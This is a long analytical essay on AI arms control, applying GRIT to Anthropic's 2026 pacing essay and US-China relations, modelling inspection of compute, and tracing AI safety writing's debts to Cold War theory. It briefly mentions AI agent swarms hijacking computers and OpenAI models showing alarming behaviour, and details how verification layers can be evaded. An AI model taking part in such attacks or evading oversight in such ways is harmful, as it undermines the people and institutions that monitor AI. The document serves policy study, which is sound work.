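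Alan Collins argued that Gorbachev's policy resembled GRIT and helped to end the Cold War. In *Reply* (1999), he called Gorbachev's use of the strategy "perhaps unconscious", which concedes that nobody announced a series of initiatives. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph accepted that GRIT played a part in ending the military conflict, but insisted that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. In his view, Washington also wanted the Soviet Union to become more liberal, and doubted that Gorbachev could survive and deliver on his promises.

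Collins argues instead that the American response was slow because the Reagan administration pocketed the concessions and took them as proof that its toughness was working. That was reasonable from its point of view, since an exploiter with a failing economy might also have cut its army. Concessions from a country under heavy pressure therefore belong nearer to the 0.8 case than to the 0.3 case. Pressure may produce more concessions, but each is weaker evidence of good intentions.

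### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which came closer to Osgood's rules than anything an AI company had done before. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the July break-ins could be followed by worse attacks. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

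Amodei set out three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

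The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay the same day. On 29 September there was an accord at the White House. Companies and governments made several other moves that autumn. The table separates what they did from what they said they would do.

| Date | Event | Act or words |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Words that commit it to an act |
| 12 September | Heads of rival companies endorse the essay | Words |
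| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Acts, prompted by its own models' behaviour |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Promises |
| 29 September | White House accord | Promises |
| 9 November | OpenAI, Anthropic and others sign the Paris Call | Promises |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay | Act |

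The endorsements are almost no evidence of who is trustworthy, because a company that meant to exploit Anthropic's openness would have endorsed it too. The later accord was more meaningful, since breaking a promise made at the White House is embarrassing. But GRIT is supposed to make negotiated agreements possible, and an agreement reciprocates Anthropic's openness only when a rival makes a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as opening its own training process to outsiders. The Paris Call, six weeks after the accord, did not oblige anyone to do that.

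Anthropic's own promise was a good first step. Letting evaluators watch it work does little harm to an honest developer but a lot to one that is cutting corners, so the promise could be a costly signal. The strength of that signal depends on what embedded evaluators can check. Anthropic also kept its chips, models and freedom to speed up again, as Osgood would have advised.

In other respects the essay departs from Osgood's rules. Amodei published a sequence of steps, but only the first was for Anthropic to take, and he wrote that they need not come strictly in order. He also called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic, whereas Osgood would have had him invite them to reciprocate and wait. Amodei's approach probably suits companies better, because a legislature can compel them and nobody could compel the Soviet Union. But if the law requires every company to be open,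 openness no longer shows which ones are trustworthy.

Anthropic took a second, more expensive step in November, when it delayed its next model. Two steps of increasing size are at least the start of a series. But the September plan hadn't announced a delay, and Amodei presented the delay as a step towards the laws he wanted, not as a reward for anything a rival had done. For GRIT to work, the rival must be able to see that its response led to the next concession.

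A simpler explanation for September is that all the companies were responding to the same pressure, which had come from the break-ins and the employees' statement since July, weeks before Amodei's essay. If the essay had caused the change, rivals should have acted after it and roughly in proportion to it. But OpenAI's most expensive acts followed alarming results from its own models, and the endorsements came too quickly to reflect any change in what those companies were doing.

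Common pressure fits these facts better than reciprocity does. The two can work together, since a company under pressure may find it easier to act when a competitor has shown how. But the point Reagan's officials made about concessions under pressure also applies here. When the public is frightened and lawmakers are drafting bills, even a reckless company will promise to be careful, so the promise tells competitors little about what the company would do once attention moves elsewhere.

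China had no real part in the exchange. It appears only in the third step of Amodei's plan, as one of the authoritarian governments that democracies should approach "to the extent this is possible". The promises of 25 and 26 September came out of separate talks between the two governments, and neither made a concession first to encourage the other to follow. An evaluator in San Francisco may reassure OpenAI or a senator, but Beijing has no particular reason to trust that evaluator's reports.

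### A sequence for Washington and Beijing

The United States is the better candidate to begin a GRIT sequence between the two governments, because it has the lead and far more computing power, and so can better survive a betrayal. Its concessions would also be harder to dismiss as weakness than Gorbachev's were. The following series would take about six months.

| Time | American step | Answer that Washington invites |
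|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Publish the first three steps with their dates, and say which powers it will keep | Name an official who can reply |
| Week 3 | Give Beijing a detailed account of a past incident involving an American model | A similar account of a Chinese incident |
| Week 8 | Let evaluators from a neutral country work inside one leading developer | The same at one Chinese developer |
| Week 14 | Have the leading developers delay their next large training runs by 60 days | A similar delay, or a strong open-weight model held back |
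| Week 24, only if China has answered | License a limited number of chips for Chinese data centres that admit the evaluators | Permanent access for the evaluators |

The other side's responses don't have to mirror the steps. Bidgood sees this as an advantage of GRIT because it allows for asymmetric bargains and more than two parties. China could offer restraint in releasing open-weight models, where it is strong, in exchange for chips, which it lacks. If Chinese hackers used the incident report to attack American networks, Washington would withhold the next report, explain why, and leave the rest of the series in place. If China didn't respond at all, Washington would complete the first three dated steps and stop before the one involving chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* expresses hope for a gradual process of this kind, in which each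 reassurance makes the other side's intentions look less malign.

The sequence is most likely to fail at the training delay. An American government that wanted to exploit the delay could announce it and continue training in an unmonitored data centre. If Chinese officials think this is easy, they will put the chance that an exploiter would announce a delay at 0.8 or more, and the announcement will hardly raise their trust. The neutral evaluators can check only the data centres they know about.

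Even a genuine delay may be too small to prove much. Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining sets progress back two or three days, so 60 days might set it back about four, or roughly 2 percent of a six-month lead. In the model above, exploiters refuse to fake a first step only if its stake is at least twice the initial level of trust, so a 2 percent step would separate the two types only if trust were no higher than 1 percent. If AI offers permanent military superiority, almost any concession that a government would dare to make is worth faking. Bidgood reports that the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler raised the general problem that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a rival who behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the temptation is greater.

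The delay would also face domestic obstacles in both countries. It would fall on private companies, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. A company that thinks its American competitors are cheating will press for an exemption. Hardliners in Beijing could reason as Reagan's officials did and take each American concession as a sign that China's pressure was working. Others would suspect that a mutual delay was meant to keep China permanently six months behind.

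Finally, the whole series lasts about as long as the American lead. Shortening the series would help but would leave Beijing less time to respond. Washington could reduce the danger by starting with steps that are worth taking even if Beijing never responds, such as a detailed incident report, which may help Chinese engineers prevent an accident that would also hurt Americans.

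## Verifying limits on dual-use software

Two governments that agree to limit AI each need a way to verify that the other is complying. This is hard with software because it is dual-use, meaning the same program can do both harmless and dangerous work, and because outsiders can see very little of it. Critics of AI agreements often conclude that nobody could verify one. Whether they are right depends partly on how good verification has to be.

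### How much inspection is enough

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, provided they catch enough that a government expects to lose by cheating. Suppose that a government gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement, and that they catch it with probability *p*. Complying is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

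| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if caught | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.87 |

In the top row, inspectors can miss more than half of all violations and still deter a government that weighs its chances. If the gain from a breakout doubles, they have to catch 57 percent of violations. The bottom row is closer to what people fear from AI, a gain so large that a government would accept almost any penalty for cheating.

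The loss also depends on whether anyone acts on what the inspectors find. In a 2026 paper from the American think tank NIPP, a sceptic of arms control complains that the United States is so reluctant to endanger an agreement that it keeps observing it long after its opponents have stopped. Suppose a cheat gains 4 if it goes unpunished and loses 6 if it is punished. A government that punishes only half of the violations it discovers then has to discover 80 percent of them to deter cheating. If it punishes less than 40 percent, even perfect inspection is not enough.

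Inspectors must also detect violations in time. Paul Nitze told the US Senate in 1988 that verification of the INF Treaty would be effective if the United States could discover a militarily significant violation early enough to deny Moscow the benefit. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs 12 months to succeed, they discover it in time with probability 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, which is enough to deter cheating in the top row of the table. If it needs only six months, the probability drops to 26 percent, which is too low to deter cheating.

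### Why governments refuse inspectors

Rivals seldom agree to inspection, even if imperfect inspection would be enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse because inspectors learn too much. A visitor who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a government could open its bases and factories until the other side was satisfied.

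In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it, either with spies and satellites alone or with the first state's cooperation. An agreement must allow enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns by attacking or building more weapons. If access revealed only whether the first state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would "never need be perfect".

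Suppose *p* has to reach 0.4. Spies and satellites alone achieve 0.2, visits to buildings raise this to 0.35, and access to the machines inside raises it to 0.6. If a government can tolerate visits to its buildings but not access to its machines, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to a race.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused any general limit without them. The naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which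 spies could count in the shipyards.

Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without on-site inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987 was an exception, and Coe and Vaynman attribute it to a change in how dangerous the two governments thought inspection would be. A new leader can bring about such a change. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic political upheaval, including a change of leadership, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

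The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But that figure measures only the size of the races, and other factors also kept the rivals from reaching agreements. Domestic politics was one, though Coe and Vaynman trace it to the same trade-off. Each side refused inspections strict enough to convince the other side's hawks that cheating would be deterred.

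For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy looks severe, but in different ways for the two main rivals. American data centres mostly belong to civilian companies in a country with a free press, so an inspector would learn fewer state secrets there than at a missile base. But the weights and training methods of the leading models are stored on the machines the inspector would check. China has less of a lead to protect, but it keeps more secret in other areas. Washington would learn how well its export controls are working just from a count of China's working AI chips.

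An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's reasoning to AI and warns that better inspection might not be enough. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and would remain vulnerable to each other. Rivals might have no such basis for restraint if an AI race could end in a lasting monopoly.

### Missiles, chemical plants, chips and weights

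The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two variables and apply them to 24 technologies that states have used for weapons. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell permitted from forbidden uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is highly integrated.

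Rockets show how much it matters whether military and civilian uses of a technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had become much larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Coe and Vaynman credit better American surveillance, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the changes in the rockets. Both probably contributed.

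By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian and military nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell apart, but they are not widely integrated with other military systems. The same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, yet an inspector who tours a plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection and saw that inspection would reassure Moscow.

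| Technology | Can outsiders tell forbidden from permitted uses? | How widely is it used? | What kind of limit is practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since the early 1970s | Yes, from silos and launch sites | Narrowly | A cap that satellites can check |
| Chemical plants | Rarely from outside, since pesticides and nerve agents need similar equipment | Everywhere in industry, but chemical weapons are a military niche | A ban, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
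| AI chips | They can recognise the chips but not the work the chips are doing | Throughout the economy and increasingly in armed forces | A count of chips, plus special devices to check their use |
| Model weights | Hardly at all | Wherever people use AI | Rules about what people do with them |

The rows on chips and weights extend Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, which treats AI as a whole. They class AI with technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call a dead zone for arms control. The other five in their data are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only real agreement covering any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reason, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead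 of capabilities.

Five cases are not many, and governments had other reasons to avoid limits on trucks or drones. The pessimism seems justified for model weights but too strong for AI chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make. Military and civilian rockets also became easier to tell apart, although nobody intended this to help arms control. Chip designers could deliberately make military and civilian uses of chips easier to tell apart.

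### What software does to the arms control toolkit

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds recurring objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, comes mostly from private companies and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI. It is therefore worth asking how each difference affects a particular policy tool.

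Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Inspectors under the INF Treaty watched crews destroy missiles, but inspectors who watched a company delete a model would learn nothing about other copies. Copying therefore defeats caps on the number of copies, supervised destruction, and export controls on a model that has already leaked, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. It doesn't defeat a limit on training, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on computing power work best at the training stage, since running a finished model takes far less of it. But running a million copies at once still takes a great many chips, so inspectors might notice a secret project of that size.

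The same AI model can help a chemist find a drug or a poison, so a ban on a type of model, like the INF Treaty's ban on a type of missile, would not work. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 solved a similar problem by defining a weapon by its purpose. Inspectors check whether the kinds and quantities of chemicals at a plant make sense for its declared business. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check whether the computing power a company uses for a task makes sense for that task, which might expose a large weapons project but not a single dangerous conversation. An agreement could still set rules about conduct. It could also require safeguards, because testers can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

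Private ownership weakens exchanges of declarations. A defence ministry can declare its missiles from its own records, but a government depends on what companies tell it about AI models, as it does for AI incidents. Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit commercial plants, and the industry negotiated rules to protect its trade secrets. Private ownership may even help inspectors, since civilian engineers change jobs and talk to one another more freely than officers at a missile base.

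Models can also become more capable after their initial training if a developer trains them further, connects them to new tools or gives them more time to compute an answer. A single inspection or pre-release test is therefore of limited value. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a government could pass an inspection and change the software as soon as the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. They suggest devices that would alert inspectors to any change, or permanent hardware that fixes what a system can do. However, an alert triggered by a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like evidence of a violation. Repeated tests still work, as do incident reports, which record what a model has done even if it has changed since an inspection.

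Efficiency gains gradually undermine compute thresholds and also shrink the sites that inspectors have to find. Suppose a forbidden capability takes 20,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold every year. After three years it takes about 740, which would fit into an ordinary commercial building. This weakens any system that monitors only the largest sites, though such a system can still gain time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They want verification to cover the newest models long enough for others to prepare defences. If those preparations took too long, governments could also limit chip production and perhaps restrict the most expensive algorithm experiments.

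### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could verify compliance with rules on AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Each side would first declare its large computing clusters and what it does with them. The other would have to verify that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that no undeclared work ran on the known chips, and that there were no hidden clusters. A cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would discover 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, the relevant *p* is 0.2.

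They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which would in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it runs | Almost any forbidden work on that chip | Work on chips whose security someone has broken |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and traffic between chips in the same sealed unit |
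| Power and heat sensors | Inspectors compare the readings with the declared work and rerun parts of it | Large amounts of computing that nobody declared | Work small enough to fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report in confidence | Any violation that an unwilling employee knows about | A project run by a small and loyal team |
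| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed subjects | Contradictory accounts | Well-prepared liars |
| National intelligence | Each side uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hidden sites and secret plans, without the other side's consent | Projects with good security, and anything the spies can't reveal |

The layers don't have to be very good individually. If each had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation and all six were independent, together they would detect it 47 percent of the time. They won't be fully independent, because a state that can silence its engineers can probably also tamper with a sensor. But tampering takes people, and each person involved could become a whistleblower.

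Chip records would reveal the most, but they were the least trustworthy when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Lone researchers with small budgets had broken similar security features made by leading companies. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side might also have to trust chips that the other had designed. Inspectors can't repair a flaw built into the hardware, and replacing even four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

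Separate sensors avoid much of this trouble, because both sides can examine them and companies can attach them to existing machines. But their readings are imprecise. If they are accurate to within 5 percent, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can hide the work of 5,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 5,000 would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

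The layers that rely on people need no new technology, and governments could introduce them quickly. Published lists of contributors name 287 people at OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 at Google for Gemini. If 100 people know of a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody reports it is 63 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Automating AI research therefore weakens these layers, because fewer people need to know about a violation.

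Hidden clusters are a separate problem. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check a random sample at each stage, but someone would also have to trace the millions of chips already in use. Satellites help less than they did with missile silos. A government could put a data centre underground or even under water, though it would have to hire builders and suppliers who might reveal it.

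Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Both sides could guard a small, sealed computing centre. The inspected side would load its model and records, the inspecting side would run agreed tests, and only a short result, such as pass or fail, would leave the building. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted related technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. If such a centre worked against a determined state, inspectors could examine a model without learning how to copy it, and Coe and Vaynman's two requirements would conflict less. The inspected side would still reveal some information, since inspectors must know where its data centres are, for instance, but the superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear bases.

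More sensitive checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of sites are cheating, and a sensor system flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. Only about 27 percent of alarms would come from real violations. A government that punished every alarm would soon wreck the agreement, as mistaken American accusations about Soviet nuclear tests might have done. Baker and colleagues propose that the government first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the site stop work. These steps might take too long to stop a fast breakout.

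Hardly any of these verification methods cover small-scale use. A group that runs a stolen model on a few dozen chips stays below the threshold for inspection. Only chip records and network taps might track a model at that scale, and only if it never left the monitored machines.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Machines can record what a data centre did, but often only a person can judge whether a developer is being careful. Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic promised to admit in September would make that judgment.

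Inspectors at an AI developer are well placed to notice what sensors miss. They can test a model before its release and again after the developer gives it new tools. They can compare the results in a system card with those that staff discuss among themselves, and see whether a manager cut a test short to meet a deadline. They might also learn that a group of engineers had moved to a project nobody would describe.

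Inspectors inside an AI company can't discover a secret computing cluster owned by somebody else, and they depend on the company to tell them about all of its own. They may also lack the time to read what AI systems write. If they use the company's own model to search its records, they are relying on the system they came to check.

Evaluators may also grow too familiar with their hosts. Before the 2008 crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners working inside the largest banks. A review it commissioned in 2009, led by David Beim, found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators and paying them from public funds would help, but evaluators who need a host's daily cooperation will always find it awkward to accuse that host of cheating.

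Between rival governments, the larger problem is what the evaluators would learn. A sealed computing centre can restrict its output to one word, but an evaluator can report anything he remembers. An American with employee-level access at DeepSeek, or a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, would look to the host government much like an official spy. Evaluators from neutral countries would reduce this fear, though their own governments might press them for secrets. Embedded evaluators therefore suit an agreement among companies in one country, or among allies, better than one between Washington and Beijing. Those two governments would probably have to limit evaluators to agreed questions, rely more on devices, and use intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites.

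### How growth in computing power shortens the time to respond

Inspection that is sufficient on the first day of a pause may not be two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a simulation of AI progress with a game between two countries that both stop developing stronger models. One such pause is Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

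In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its lag because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep installing chips, so that each country's computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up.

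Gan sets the value of mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country and the value of a successful secret advance at 3.2. An open race is worth 1, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. In the inspection inequality, the gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss is 1.5, so inspectors need to catch a cheat with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to do more each month to maintain that probability, which raises the cost of monitoring. The agreement is possible only while restraint, minus that cost, is worth more to each country than the race.

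| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Chance of discovery needed each month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

With these numbers, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after two years, but neither country would pay for the monitoring. Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

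| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also commit to equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

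The row on equal computing power shows that, in Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for monitoring at the assumed cost. This is discouraging, because rivals are often thought to bargain best as equals, though the two could at least begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much. The model also implies that the present American advantage in chips makes a pause easier to verify, which gives Washington a reason to negotiate before that advantage shrinks.

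These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of restraint and cheating, and the cost of monitoring, for illustration, and acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide some of them. The results can be very sensitive to such choices. With the simulation's own risks, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, restraint is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost at once.

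Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower's model overtakes the leader's frozen one. That assumption fits a world where even a temporary lead is decisive. But in the simulation, a leader that waited until the scheduled end of a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Deterrence here means only that cheating isn't worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway, through bad judgement or desperation, would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

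Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle. If opening up to inspectors reduced each country's payoff by 0.2 in Gan's units, whatever it did afterwards, the agreement would end in about month 14.6 instead of month 18.9. If the reduction were more than 0.64, neither country would sign. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which would shorten the agreement further. Repeated renewals could lengthen it, since each country would then have future cooperation to lose.

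The general trend is more believable than any of the dates. In every variation that starts with some time to respond, that time shrinks as computing power grows. A long agreement would therefore need inspection that improves every year, or a restart date before that time runs out.

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but negotiators could limit it too. If neither country added chips during a pause, a secret project begun in the second year would have no more computing power than one begun on the first day. New chips are easier to count than almost anything else in AI. Such a limit would restrict ordinary uses, since the same chips are used to answer customers' questions. Secret work on better algorithms could also still shorten the time to respond.

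## What AI safety writing borrowed, reinvented and missed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. None of its seven references is about arms control or international relations. Thirteen years later, Gan opened a paper on verifying an AI pause with Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control. People who disagree about whether AI safety writers neglected Cold War theory can each cite one of these papers.

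This section counts an idea as borrowed if a text cites its source or the tradition it comes from, reinvented if the same mechanism appears without a citation or any known influence, and missed if nobody has proposed anything comparable. An idea can also be neglected in three senses. AI writers may not cite it, they may cite it without working out how it would apply to AI, or governments and companies may not act on it. An idea can be neglected in one sense but not another. For example, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, whether or not their officials had read about the idea. Reference lists are also imperfect evidence, because a writer can know a book without citing it, or cite it without using it.

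### An early model of the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team would mind a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

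Suppose there are *n* teams, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. The table uses the paper's formulas for this case and two others, all with *μ* = 1.5.

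| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. More information also makes one more likely, whereas Schelling thought that accurate numbers could stop a missile race.

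The two results differ because the models make different assumptions. Schelling's rivals want to feel safe and can stop once they do. The AI teams want a prize that only one can win, and their capabilities are fixed, so news of a close rival can only change how much safety they give up. Which model fits better depends on whether developers hurry because they imagine that a rival is close or because they know it. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and know this, which favours the more pessimistic model, that of the AI teams. Governments that can't see into each other's data centres may be closer to Schelling's case. The missing citation matters because a reader who knew only one of the two arguments would get one-sided advice about disclosure.

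Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They add that secrecy, which reduces risk in their model, can hinder trust. These ideas were already familiar in arms control under other names, so they count as reinvented.

Researchers reconnected the two traditions fairly soon. In 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races, according to Hatz. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

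Some reinvention is almost unavoidable. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make developers more likely to cooperate: more trust in the others, more to gain from mutual restraint, less to lose from being exploited, less to gain from exploiting others, and more to lose if everyone races. Jervis gave the same five in 1978, but anyone can derive them without reading him, from the game's four payoffs and the chance that the rival will cooperate.

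### "Moloch"

Many AI researchers know the problem of races from a blog post, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which a god who demands child sacrifice stands for modern civilisation. He uses it for situations in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead, their rivals do the same, and all end up worse off with their relative positions unchanged. His 14 examples include cancer, corporate subsidies and fish farms that pollute the lake they share.

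Goedecke calls it one of this century's most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers. El and Zou later used the name Moloch in a paper on AI agents that compete with one another, and Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces that use to the piece.

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" briefly discusses arms races as its eighth example of a coordination failure. Alexander argues that countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence because any country that doesn't may be invaded. For the world as a whole, "the best solution is world peace and no country having an army at all", but no country can bring this about alone. The essay therefore considers only racing and complete disarmament. Schelling and Halperin studied the options in between, in which rivals stay armed and hostile but remove particular dangers.

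In the essay, Alexander also says little about agreements that nobody enforces. He thinks governments escape competitive traps by making agreements and enforcing them, and he extends this to guilds, religions and students who shun cheats. But competition puts pressure on these institutions too, so he hopes for a friendly superintelligence strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. Schelling assumed that nobody could police the superpowers, and he thought each side's expectation that the other would respond in kind could provide much of the restraint that policing would. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes the related objection that cooperation often survives because most such dilemmas are repeated and people are not entirely selfish.

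Alexander borrows openly from game theory, naming the prisoner's dilemma, but cites no writer on arms control. He passed on to AI researchers a memorable account of the trap. His pessimism about voluntary agreements is reasonable for a thousand competing companies, but less so for two governments or the handful of companies at the frontier, which can watch one another.

### What governance researchers read

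By 2018, people who studied the politics of AI were reading the Cold War literature closely. Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018) is a reading list that grew out of a two-week course at Yale on arms control and arms races. Zwetsloot calls Schelling and Halperin's book "the best and most readable introduction" still to many of the strategic questions, and assigns its chapters on inspection and on regulating an agreement. The list also includes three other works by Schelling, Jervis's work on the security dilemma, and an early version of Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection. Zwetsloot warned that little thinking had yet been done on arms control and AI together.

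Allan Dafoe, whom Zwetsloot thanks for advice, published a research agenda for the field the same year. It cites legal research on why states comply with arms control agreements. In the summary of his CISAC talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe said that AI governance work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise".

| Text | Arms control writers it cites |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | None |
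| Alexander, 2014 | None, though he uses the term "Schelling point" |
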